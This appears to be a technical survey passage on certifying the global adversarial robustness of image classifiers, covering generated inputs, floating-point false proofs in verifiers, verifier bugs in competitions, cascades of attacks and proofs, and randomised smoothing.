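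### Can a generative model supply more inputs?

*GREAT Score*, by Li, Chen and Ho, measures global robustness on generated images instead of real ones. The images come from a generative model, which learns from a collection of images and can then produce as many new ones as the user wants. For each generated image, the method runs the classifier once, subtracts the highest other output from the output for the correct class, and multiplies the difference by √(π/2), or about 1.25. The global score is the average over 500 images. Each image takes 7 to 38 milliseconds, about 450 to 1,800 times less than AutoAttack takes on the same networks.

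They state that the average is a certified lower bound on the average true radius, measured by straight-line (L2) distance, but a small example shows that it is not. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the class changes at 0.5. No input can have a true radius above 0.5. But if the classifier's outputs switch steeply from 0 to 1 at that point, nearly every correctly classified input scores about 1.25. The proof limits the effect of shifting the random numbers from which the generator makes an image, then wrongly applies this limit to changes in the image itself.

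The score does help compare networks. Its ranking of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks had a correlation of 0.66 with the RobustBench ranking, which rose to 0.90 after Li, Chen and Ho tuned the outputs using attack results. For a guarantee, though, we need a sound check on each generated image, and generated images that closely resemble real ones.

Li, Chen and Ho's results allow a rough estimate of how closely robustness on generated images matches robustness on real ones. They ran AutoAttack on 500 images from StyleGAN2, their best generator for CIFAR-10, and also list published results for real test images. On average, the 17 networks classified 85.6% of generated images and 74.8% of real ones correctly even under AutoAttack. Every network scored higher on generated images, by between 5 and 14 percentage points.

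Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability for any event, so a difference of 11 points in this one event means that Λ is at least about 0.11. With 500 images, sampling error could account for a few of those points but not most of them. Since 0.11 is larger than p_min in both of Blohm and colleagues' settings, the mismatch formula would give no bound. The difference is also in the dangerous direction, because generated images make the networks look more robust than they are.

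Newer generators may come closer to the true distribution. Li, Chen and Ho found that generators with a higher image-quality score gave rankings closer to RobustBench's, and they cite proofs that some generators approach the true distribution under certain conditions. But a generator learns from a finite collection too. If its training images don't include an unusual way of writing a seven, it is unlikely to produce one, and drawing a million samples doesn't change that.

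### Writing down how the inputs arise

In some domains, people know enough about how inputs arise to write the generator themselves. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic program, which builds an input from a series of random choices, to produce handwritten characters in 50 classes. Experts decide the choices and how they depend on each other, and real examples then determine the probabilities.

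They want the program to concentrate on images that people find meaningful, avoid the true boundaries between classes, and produce samples quickly. The second requirement is questionable for a guarantee about real use, because real handwriting includes characters halfway between two letters, and leaving them out makes a network look more robust. A confidence threshold reduces this problem, since a good network should be unsure about such characters. But networks are sometimes confident about ambiguous inputs, and a guarantee should count those cases.

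Li, Zhao and colleagues also ran much smaller experiments than their method would allow. The program could supply any number of characters, but they used at most 800 because their local check took about 104 seconds per character on a desktop computer. The check estimates what share of random perturbations changes the class, down to 10^(−15). As with the adversarial density of Baluta and colleagues, a tiny share does not rule out an adversarial example.

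To cover more characters in the same time, they ran the full check on 60 of them and predicted the results for the rest from quicker measurements. The results illustrate another way in which extra samples can stop helping. They repeated each experiment 30 times and measured how much the estimated share of robust characters varied:

| Characters in total | Fully checked | Variation when tolerating a share of 10^(−5) | Variation when tolerating a share of 10^(−15) |
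|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 2.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 60 | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 400 | 60 | 0.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 800 | 60 | 0.4 points | 2.8 points |

Adding characters keeps reducing the variation for the easier target. For the harder one, the variation hardly changes after 200 characters, presumably because the main source of error is then the predictions, which are still based on the same 60 full checks.

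One advantage of a hand-coded program over a learned generator is that experts can read and dispute its assumptions. Nobody has a comparable program for photographs, because their objects, lighting and backgrounds vary in too many ways to write down. Even for handwriting, nobody knows how far the program's outputs are from real inputs.

Both kinds of generator support an exact guarantee about their own output. A claim such as "fewer than 1% of confident images from this generator are fragile" involves no mismatch, and the user can draw unlimited samples. This can be useful when the generator is a simulator that engineers already trust for other tests. Extending the claim to real inputs again requires a small Λ.

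*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes the same weakness in its own method, which uses a generative model to define the real-world changes a classifier should withstand. The verified property is only as good as the model's representation of those changes, so the paper proposes that people review both the generated changes and the counterexamples. Reviewers can then remove unrealistic images, but they are much less likely to notice which kinds of real images the model never generates.

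## Can a formal check be wrong?

A sound verifier never certifies a fragile input if it computes with exact numbers. In practice, it can be wrong because computers round numbers, the program can contain bugs, and the network it analyses can differ slightly from the one in use. Any of these can cause a false proof, where the verifier certifies a fragile input, or a false alarm, where it reports an adversarial example that doesn't exist. False alarms only make a guarantee weaker than necessary, but false proofs can make it untrue.

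### How rounding can change the predicted class

Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 1.2·10⁻⁷ apart, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to the nearest available number. Suppose that at the worst point in a ball, the margin is the sum of five terms:

1 + 4·10⁻⁸ + 4·10⁻⁸ − 1 − 2·10⁻⁸ = 6·10⁻⁸.

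The exact margin is positive, so the class stays the same. The computed margin depends on the order of the additions:

| Order of the additions | Computed margin |
|---|---|
| as written, from left to right | −2·10⁻⁸ |
| the two terms of 4·10⁻⁸ first, then the rest | about 10·10⁻⁸ |
| 1 and −1 first, then the rest | 6·10⁻⁸ |

In the first row, adding 4·10⁻⁸ to 1 gives 1, because 1 is the nearest representable number to the sum. Both small positive terms disappear, so the margin becomes negative.

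A verifier that adds the terms in the third order correctly proves that the exact margin is positive, but a deployed network that adds them from left to right predicts the other class. Rounding inside the verifier can also make a proof invalid by raising a lower bound from just below zero to just above it.

Users rarely choose the order. It depends on the software library, the algorithm and the hardware, so moving a network to another machine can change its outputs slightly. Lower precision has a much larger effect. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that some accelerators use, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are almost 0.008 apart.

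### Attacks on verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs on which rounding makes a proof false. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Starting from an image that MIPVerify had certified, they:

1. Dimmed the image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
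2. Used MIPVerify to find the point in the ball with the smallest margin.
3. Made random changes of at most 2·10⁻⁷ per pixel around that point, staying within the ball, until the network's prediction changed.

They tried 32 images from each of the two datasets on five implementations of the same convolution, 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they found an adversarial example in a ball that MIPVerify had certified, so the proof was false for the network as it actually runs. The most vulnerable implementation, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, had adversarial examples in 32 of its 64 cases.

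Jia and Rinard tuned the brightness to within 10⁻⁷ to reach the edge of what MIPVerify would certify. A randomly drawn image would almost never be that close to the edge, so their result is not an estimate of how often false proofs occur on ordinary images.

False proofs were harder to get from CROWN. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds are so loose that when it certifies a ball, the true margin is usually far larger than any rounding error. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design a network with one logit fixed at 10⁻⁷ and another that is zero in exact arithmetic but can exceed 10⁻⁷ after rounding.

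A search for the largest certifiable radius also pushes the bound towards zero, but usually not nearly as close. In the earlier binary search on the toy network, the bound at the returned radius was 0.0625, about half a million times the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1. A complete verifier with a very fine search would leave a smaller margin.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues attacked a complete verifier by designing the network rather than changing the image. Rounding hid a backdoor in the network, an input pattern that switches the predicted class. Slightly perturbing the weights defeated this particular attack. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently once deployed. Every verifier they tested gave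 false proofs. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed network computes.

These attacks matter most when someone else supplies the network, such as when a company accepts a supplier's model because a verifier certified it. Developers who trained the network themselves have less reason to expect weights designed to exploit rounding.

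### Bugs that benchmarks have exposed

To detect a false proof, we need to know the right answer independently of the verifier. Zhou and colleagues used the 206 adversarial examples they had hidden from attacks, since any proof that covers one of them must be false.

The version of α,β-CROWN from the 2024 competition gave false proofs on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small windows of an image with their averages. With its usual method of splitting ReLUs, it certified all ten balls with hidden adversarial examples in those networks. NeuralSAT made the same ten errors. Both tools use auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling as if neighbouring windows never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

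Blohm and colleagues use this library for their LiRPA check. The bug would affect a guarantee only if the network had such a pooling layer, but it shows that agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence when they share code.

Marabou's 2023 version gave 29 false proofs on one network with tanh activations and two vision transformers. Its developers suspected that the connection to an external solver caused them, but nobody had confirmed this.

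*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents 225 queries that have no adversarial example, so any reported counterexample is a false alarm. One construction uses pairs of numbers, z and 2γ − z, where z depends on the input and γ is positive. The larger of the two is always at least γ, so a logit built from it stays positive everywhere. A verifier that bounds the two numbers separately does not capture this relationship and needs much more computation.

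Marabou produced five false alarms, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT produced none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances, especially where the tested radius was 99.9% of the exact radius.

Some labels are more certain than others. For 22 queries, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically for a point on the decision boundary from 50 random starts and found none. This search is closer to an attack than to a proof. For another 31, they calculated the exact radius with an optimisation program, whose solver can make rounding errors.

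A separate test with non-robust queries revealed a bug that caused false proofs. One routine checked the rival classes in turn but returned only the result for the last one. For example, if the fourth class could overtake the predicted one but the tenth could not, the verifier could report the input as robust. The developers have corrected this bug too.

### Incorrect results in the verification competition

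Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for eight of the thirteen tools in the main track of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Queries settled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Agate is an early prototype. The remaining five tools, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had no incorrect results.

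These counts combine false proofs with claimed violations for which the tool supplied no valid counterexample. We can narrow this down a little for NeuralSAT, which made 86 of its errors on a language benchmark with 418 robust and 662 non-robust queries. It correctly proved 390 of the robust queries, so at most 28 of the errors were on robust queries and at least 58 were on non-robust ones. Each error on a non-robust query was either a false proof or a correct verdict without a valid counterexample.

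α,β-CROWN's only error was on SoundnessBench, where it also found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 queries. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in that benchmark had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 version includes robust queries as well. Another benchmark takes its answers from logic. It translates 100 logical formulas into ReLU networks, and a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

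Most competition queries have no known answer, so a tool that gives a false proof earns full points if nobody finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from 2023, when Marabou claimed proofs for an entire vision transformer benchmark and its results later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. I would want an independent check before relying on ACT's result, because ACT proved far fewer queries than α,β-CROWN on several other image benchmarks, although it may handle vision transformers better.

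Rounding also makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the specification, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample to the relaxed one. The 2026 organisers require the input to lie exactly within the permitted region and run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

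### How to prevent false proofs

Outward rounding prevents rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic from invalidating its bounds. After each operation, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the exact result stays between them. Some incomplete verifiers already do this. Jia and Rinard expect it to be more practical than exact arithmetic for complete verifiers, but they did not measure the overhead of either.

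Outward rounding does not automatically cover the deployed network. In the five-term example, adding the terms in the third order with outward rounding still gives a positive lower bound, but the network adds them from left to right and gets −2·10⁻⁸. To cover every order, the verifier can use a standard error bound, which is the number of additions times half the spacing between floating-point numbers just above 1 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. Here the bound is about 4.8·10⁻⁷, so the verifier should not certify a margin of 6·10⁻⁸. The bound grows with the number of terms, and a different convolution algorithm or precision requires a new calculation.

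A simpler option is to certify an input only if the bound on the margin exceeds some small positive number, such as 0.001. The largest margin that Jia and Rinard's random changes overcame was 0.00032, so this threshold would probably have prevented their successes. It lowers the radius that CROWN certifies at the centre of the toy network by only about 0.0003. But without an analysis of rounding errors it guarantees nothing, and someone building a malicious network can scale up its logits until the threshold is too small to matter.

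Rounding errors also disappear if the network's values lie on a coarse enough grid. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, exact sums of their products are multiples of s₀s₁. Rounding to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact answer, as long as the total error is less than s₀s₁/2. The developer must build the network this way, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks robustly.

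A verifier can still have bugs. To help catch errors they cause, it can produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, much simpler program can check. In the toy network's branch-and-bound proof at radius 0.4, the certificate would list the three cases and the linear bound used in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the ball and that each bound is positive, without searching for the proof again. The checker's work still grows with the number of cases, and it must interpret the network correctly and account for rounding.

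Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing tools are tied to particular verifiers and so cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require certificates for proofs. Tools already have to supply counterexamples, which are much easier to check.

Running an attack inside every certified ball is another safeguard. On a small network like FeedForward, PGD adds almost no computing time to the proofs. If it finds an adversarial example, either the proof is wrong or the deployed network differs from the verified one. An attack should quickly expose a bug like the one in the rival-class routine, which can affect inputs with obvious adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues kept only adversarial examples that attacks missed, so this check would not have exposed the pooling bug on their networks.

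A more sensitive test compares the verifier's intermediate bounds with values from real runs of the network. If the verifier's bounds for a unit are 0 and 2 but some point in the ball gives 2.3, the bounds are wrong even if no class changes. ACT includes such a check. Each test point needs only one run, but passing the test does not prove that the bounds hold everywhere.

### What false proofs do to the global guarantee

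A verifier that sometimes gives false proofs has a miss rate, which we must add to the sampling bound as we do for PGD. If the verifier wrongly certifies 0.1% of confident inputs at radius ρ, Blohm and colleagues' 5% guarantee becomes 5.1%.

The competition suggests that the rate of false proofs can be low for the best tools. α,β-CROWN gave 1,982 correct proofs and made one error, which may not have been a false proof. But these were difficult queries on selected networks, and the count includes only detected errors. A low average across networks can also mislead a user whose own network is affected by a bug. The pooling bug led to false proofs for all ten hidden examples on two networks and for none on the others.

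For a network from a trusted source and randomly drawn inputs, I would worry more about bugs than about 32-bit rounding, because very few inputs should have margins small enough for rounding to matter. Rounding is a bigger concern if the deployed network uses lower precision than the verified one, because storing the weights in a coarser format changes them slightly, which can shift the outputs by far more than 10⁻⁷.

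PGD is easier to apply to the deployed version, since users can test any adversarial example it finds on the actual hardware. But a verifier's errors are easier to reduce permanently, because fixing a bug in a shared library benefits every later proof, while a stronger attack can still miss adversarial examples.

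## Can a cheap check be combined with an expensive one?

PGD can show that an input is fragile, and linear bounds can show that it is robust. A cascade therefore runs a longer search only on the inputs that neither method settles.

### The cascade

Suppose a user has fixed a confidence level κ and a radius ρ in advance. The cascade then goes like this:

1. Draw a random sample and keep the inputs with confidence at least κ.
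2. Attack each of them with PGD at radius ρ.
3. Try linear bounds on every survivor.
4. Run branch and bound on the inputs still undecided. Stop each search at a time limit.

If PGD breaks no input and steps 3 and 4 prove every survivor robust, no confident input in the sample has a true radius below ρ. The user then has the same formal guarantee as if a complete verifier had checked every input. PGD's misses do not weaken this guarantee, because any fragile input that PGD fails to break still goes to the verifier.

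Running PGD first saves time when the run is going to fail, but a successful run still needs a proof for every input. PGD can break a fragile input in a fraction of a second, whereas a verifier that only attempts proofs would use its whole time limit on it. A single broken input rules out a guarantee with no failures at that radius, so the user can stop and start again with a smaller ρ and a fresh sample.

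The total running time depends mainly on how many inputs the linear bounds leave undecided. On ConvBig, the larger of Blohm and colleagues' two networks for classifying digits, one query with linear bounds takes about 0.08 seconds, so 31,635 queries take about 40 minutes. If 1% of the inputs remain undecided and each gets up to 30 seconds of branch and bound, this adds at most 2.6 hours. If 20% remain undecided, it adds up to 2.2 days. With a sample of 459 confident inputs, the combined check takes less than four hours even if the linear bounds certify none of them.

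PGD can also supply the radii to prove for a whole robustness map. No sound check can support a higher map than PGD's from the same sample, so an input with confidence κ needs a proof only at the PGD map's value for κ, which is usually far below the input's own radius. The proof must use a very slightly smaller ball, because the map's value may be the distance to an adversarial example. If every proof succeeds, the PGD map is the true map, up to that small difference. If a proof fails, the user finds the largest radius the verifier can prove for that input and lowers the map to that radius at every confidence level up to the input's. On ConvBig, one query for each of 989,534 inputs would take about 21 hours, plus the time for inputs that linear bounds cannot settle.

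### How to count timeouts

An input still undecided at the time limit has to count as a counterexample. Dropping it from the sample is a serious mistake, because fragile inputs that PGD missed are especially likely to end up undecided. A sound verifier can never prove them robust.

Suppose 2% of confident inputs are fragile, PGD misses all of them, and branch and bound runs out of time on each. In a sample of 459, about nine inputs remain undecided. If the user drops them and reports that the other 450 passed, the calculation gives a bound of about 1%, half the true rate. Replacing the nine with newly drawn inputs causes the same error.

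The user may give undecided inputs more time or try another verifier on them. This doesn't bias the result, because the true radius doesn't depend on how long anyone searches for a proof.

A user who expects a few timeouts can also allow for them in the sample size. A 1% bound with 99% certainty takes 459 inputs if none may fail, 662 if one may fail, 838 if two may and 1,157 if four may. The user has to choose the number of allowed failures before drawing the sample. Extending a sample from 459 to 662 after one failure gives the user two chances to pass, which raises the chance of a misleading result from 1% to about 1.6%.

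### Auditing the attack with a few proofs

Another plan is to run PGD on a large sample and use proofs on a small one to measure how often PGD misses an adversarial example. Adding an upper bound on this miss rate, μ, to PGD's own bound would turn the PGD guarantee into a formal one. I derived the comparison below myself, and it is not a published result.

Let PGD attack n random confident inputs at radius ρ, and let a complete verifier check m random confident inputs at the same radius. Suppose that PGD breaks none of the n, and that the verifier proves all m robust. If we allow each half of the argument an error probability of δ/2, we get

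true failure rate < ln(2/δ)/n + ln(2/δ)/m.

A larger n shrinks the first term, but the second stays. The m proofs alone already show that

true failure rate < ln(1/δ)/m,

because a proof rules out every adversarial example in the ball, including those that PGD would have found. With m = 3,000 and δ = 0.01, the proofs alone give 0.15%. Adding 989,534 attacks gives 0.18%, which is slightly worse because the argument has to divide δ between two bounds. We could give nearly all of δ to the second term, but the result would only approach 0.15%. When failures are rare, the audit therefore gains nothing over its own proofs.

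Combining PGD with complete checks does help when failures are common. Suppose 10% of inputs are fragile at ρ, and PGD finds adversarial examples for 9.5% of all inputs and misses the other 0.5%. With 3,000 complete checks alone, a 99% interval for the failure rate extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of the estimate. Running PGD on 100,000 inputs as well measures the 9.5% precisely, leaving only the 0.5% to estimate from the 3,000 complete checks. The interval then shrinks to about 0.4 points either side. Complete checks alone would need about 36,000 inputs to reach that precision.

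The gain depends on the attack finding most of the fragile inputs. If PGD finds 5% and misses 5%, the interval shrinks only to about 1.0 percentage point either side. Undecided inputs also limit the gain, because all of them could be fragile inputs that PGD missed. On De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks trained only against attacks, the verifier left about 72% of images undecided at a radius of 2/255, so we could learn almost nothing about μ from an audit there.

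An audit therefore works well for estimating robust accuracy at a standard benchmark radius, where many inputs fail, but poorly for supporting a guarantee that failures are rare.

### Using PGD to choose the claim and proofs to test it

Using PGD to decide which robustness radii to claim can still avoid many proofs. The user builds a robustness map with PGD, holds it fixed, and draws m fresh inputs. For each input, the verifier tries to prove robustness within the radius that the map assigns to that input's confidence.

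If all 3,000 proofs succeed, the user can be 99% confident that fewer than 0.15% of new inputs have a true radius below the map's value. This bound doesn't depend on the attack's miss rate, the size of the PGD sample or the number of steps in the map. By comparison, a 15-step LiRPA map built from 31,635 inputs gives a bound of 3.75% for a new input.

The bound is tighter because the map is fixed before the test, so the test has to cover only that map, while the ε-net theorem has to cover every map the sample could have produced. If PGD has overestimated many radii, some proofs will fail, and the user will have to lower the map and test it on another fresh sample. Shrinking all the radii by, say, 20% before the first test makes this less likely.

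The 0.15% is an average over all inputs. If only 1% of inputs have confidence above 0.999, up to 15% of those inputs could have a true radius below the map's value. A user who cares about high-confidence inputs should draw the test sample from them.

### Checks that are right only with high probability

The expensive check in these plans doesn't have to be a strict proof. Some checks certify an input with high probability instead. Let α be the largest chance that such a check approves a fragile input. If a share F of confident inputs is fragile, the check fails at least (1 − α)F of them. When the sampling theorem limits the reported failures to b, it follows that

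F < b/(1 − α).

With Blohm and colleagues' 5% bound and α = 1%, this gives 5.05%. A simpler but looser version adds α to the bound, which gives 6%. The simpler version also holds if α is only an average over confident inputs, in which case the check could be wrong nearly every time on some kinds of input. Both versions require fresh random numbers for every call.

A user could instead require 99% certainty that all 31,635 calls are correct. Each call could then have an error probability of only about 3·10⁻⁷. The guarantee doesn't require such a low error probability, because a few wrong approvals do little harm if we include them in the bound.

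### Measuring the ranges inside the network

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give up strict soundness to make linear bounds tighter. Their method, PT-LiRPA, changes how a verifier finds the range of values that can enter each ReLU. Instead of computing these ranges layer by layer, as CROWN does, PT-LiRPA measures them:

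1. Draw random points from the ball, 350,000 in the main experiments, and run the network on each.
2. Record the lowest and highest value that enters each unit.
3. Widen each range to allow for extremes that the random points missed.
4. Use these ranges to draw the lines around each ReLU, and continue as in CROWN or α,β-CROWN.

Without the third step, the ranges would hold for most of the ball, but an attacker needs only one point outside them. The allowance comes from extreme value theory, which studies how the largest and smallest values in a sample behave. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the lowest and second-lowest values, the method lowers the bottom of the range by

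(Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where a describes how the values thin out towards the minimum. A wide gap between the two lowest values suggests that the true minimum may lie well below both. Under the theory's assumptions, each range is correct with probability at least 1 − 2p. For a network with k units, all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − 2kp.

The results look good. On seven networks, with ten images each, the average radius that CROWN could certify grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.6. For one image and one network, Marzari and colleagues also computed the exact range of all ten outputs. PT-LiRPA's bounds contained every exact range and were tighter than α-CROWN's. They then added the method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four benchmarks from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions:

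| Benchmark | Queries | Undecided before | Undecided after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with uneven lighting | 72 | 2 | 0 | 26 min | 7 min |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 24 | 6 | 0 | 24 min | 7 min |

PT-LiRPA classified all eight undecided queries as robust. That may be right, but no proof or exact calculation confirms it, and there are several reasons to doubt the stated confidence of at least 99%.

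First, random points rarely come near the extremes of a high-dimensional ball. If a unit adds up 784 pixels, each of which can change by up to ρ, the sum can change by as much as 784ρ at a corner of the ball. Among 350,000 random points, the largest change will be only about 75ρ, because most of the pixel changes cancel out. The allowance has to cover the other nine tenths by extrapolating from gaps between the sampled values. Simple arithmetic gives the exact range for a unit in the first layer, but not for units deeper in the network, where the same problem can arise.

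When Marzari and colleagues measured the size of the allowances, they set p = 0.01 and described the result as 99% confidence. With 1,024 units, this makes 1 − 2kp negative, so the formula gives no guarantee for the network as a whole. For the certified radii, they state that 1 − 2kp is at least 0.99, which requires p below 5·10⁻⁶ and makes the allowance more than 200,000/a times the gap between the two lowest values. Ranges that wide would hardly be tighter than CROWN's, so I would check which p the code used before relying on the 99%.

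Finally, the formula covers only one set of ranges, but branch and bound measures new ranges for every subproblem, and each set adds another chance of error.

Until someone resolves these points, I would use PT-LiRPA to find radii worth trying to prove. In a formal guarantee, an input that only PT-LiRPA certifies should count as undecided.

### Testing for adversarial density

Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO, a tool that tests whether the fraction of adversarial points in a ball, called its adversarial density, is below a threshold θ. It only runs the network on random points, so it works for any architecture. They applied it to five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units and allowed 2,000 seconds per image.

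The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tool returns "yes" if the density is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. In between, either result is acceptable.

Estimating the density directly takes many points when η is small, for example over 55 million with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO avoids most of them when the density is far from the threshold. It starts with tests that need few points, such as whether the density is clearly above 0.1. If the result is unclear, it halves the interval and runs a harder test, dividing δ among all the tests it might run. For a true density of 0.3, it needs 4,246 points. Only a density very close to the threshold requires about as many points as direct estimation.

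In their robustness experiments, Baluta and colleagues set θ and η to 0.001 and δ to 0.01, so a "yes" rules out a density above 0.2%, with a 1% chance of error. We cannot use that 1% as α for ordinary robustness, because the adversarial examples that Zhou and colleagues hid from attacks may fill so little of a ball that PROVERO would almost certainly return "yes" there. Like PGD, PROVERO has an unknown miss rate as a check for the true radius.

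The 1% does apply if we change the claim and have the check test whether more than 0.2% of the ball of radius ρ is adversarial. With a sampling bound of 5%, we can then conclude that more than 0.2% of the ball is adversarial for fewer than 5.05% of confident inputs. This conclusion about random disturbances is sound even for networks far too large for branch and bound.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on a low density around an input, but it turns this into protection against every perturbation up to a certain size by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most frequent class.

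With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, let q be the share of noisy copies that the network puts in the winning class. No perturbation with a straight-line (L2) length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can change the smoothed prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and a radius of 0.14 requires a share of about 61%.

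The formula works because an attacker who moves the image by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of any class can change only slightly. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's move, and the share falls from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ). This worst case is the same for any network.

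Nobody can compute q exactly, so the certificate uses a statistical lower bound estimated from many noisy copies, commonly about 2,000. Each copy requires one run of the network.

Smoothing is limited as a local check for Blohm and colleagues' theorem because it certifies only the smoothed classifier, not the original network. A user who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier. But if we take q as the prediction confidence, the theorem is no longer necessary, because the smoothing formula is itself a robustness map for all inputs, including those nobody has sampled. For example, every input with a share of at least 0.9 has a radius of at least 0.64.

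The hard part is then finding q, which takes thousands of runs for every new input. The radii are also small when converted to the L∞ norm used for LiRPA. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so the largest L∞ ball inside an L2 ball of radius 0.14 has a radius of about 0.00036, less than a tenth of one brightness level.

### Calibrating a cheap proxy against a sound certificate

Zargarbashi and colleagues use sampling to avoid most of those runs. Their proxy certificate approves an input if the network's score for the predicted class, on a single noisy copy, exceeds a threshold λ. They choose λ by comparing the proxy with the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred images, which need no labels:

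1. Run the full certificate once on each calibration image. An image that it certifies cannot lead to a false approval.
2. Make one noisy copy of each remaining image and record its score.
3. Choose the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of these uncertified images.

The method is a form of conformal prediction. To keep false approvals under attack to 5%, the proxy must meet a stricter limit on clean images, because an attacker will move the image in whatever direction helps most. By the smoothing bound, for a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, an event with a probability of 2.7% on the clean image can reach at most 5% under attack, so the limit is 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the rule adds one to the number of uncertified images that the proxy approves and divides by 501. The result must not exceed 2.7%, so the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified images.

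Larger radii require stricter limits and more calibration images. At radius 0.5, the limit is 0.41%, and the proxy approves nothing with fewer than 244 images.

On ImageNet with a residual network, the proxy did well at small radii:

| L2 radius | Full certificate | Proxy | False approvals | Average runs with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% | 779 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 992 |
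| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% | 1,462 |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none | – | – |

Both methods need 50 runs to choose the class by majority vote. The full certificate needs another 1,950 runs and the proxy needs one more, so using the proxy reduces the total from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. One variant needs only one run in total because it uses the same noisy copy to choose the class and decide whether to approve the image, but its guarantee covers only that randomised prediction. Another variant uses 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image to set a less cautious threshold. With a vision transformer at radius 0.5, this raised the share of approved images from 37.5% to 49.8% without adding runs for new images.

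The last column of the table refers to the fallback, which runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14, the two together approve 72.4% of images, slightly more than the full certificate alone, because the proxy's false approvals remain. The average of 779 runs assumes that the proxy rejects 39.9% of images. If it approves 56.1%, it rejects 43.9%, and the average would be about 857 runs. With either average, the fallback saves a little more than half of the computation at this radius, but it saves only about a quarter at radius 0.5.

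The fallback is similar to the cascade but gives a weaker guarantee. The cascade first applies sound linear bounds, so it can safely skip the slower search on any input they approve. The fallback's fast check can wrongly approve an input, and the full certificate is then never run on it.

The guarantee is marginal, so the 5% limit is an average over all future inputs. If the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approvals could be false. False approvals can be more common in some classes than in others. In a test on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 6% of all approvals were false, but 12% were false for cats and deer. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Blohm and colleagues' bound, by contrast, holds for at least 99% of samples.

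These averages make the proxy unsuitable as the local check in a robustness map. If only 5% of inputs reach a given confidence, all the false approvals could be among them, and the conditional bound would be useless. A stricter limit would take more calibration. Keeping false approvals to 0.1% at radius 0.14 would require at least 2,660 images with full certificates.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images with a version of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers. The proxy's false-approval rate stayed below 2% at every radius. This agrees with the theory, although a stronger attack could have found more false approvals.

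Their proof requires only that the certificate used for calibration be sound. A user could therefore replace smoothing with branch and bound on the few hundred calibration images and keep the original network as the classifier. Each new input would then take two runs, one for the class and one on a noisy copy for the approval. They have not tested this combination, which would work only if the verifier could prove the network robust on most of the calibration images.
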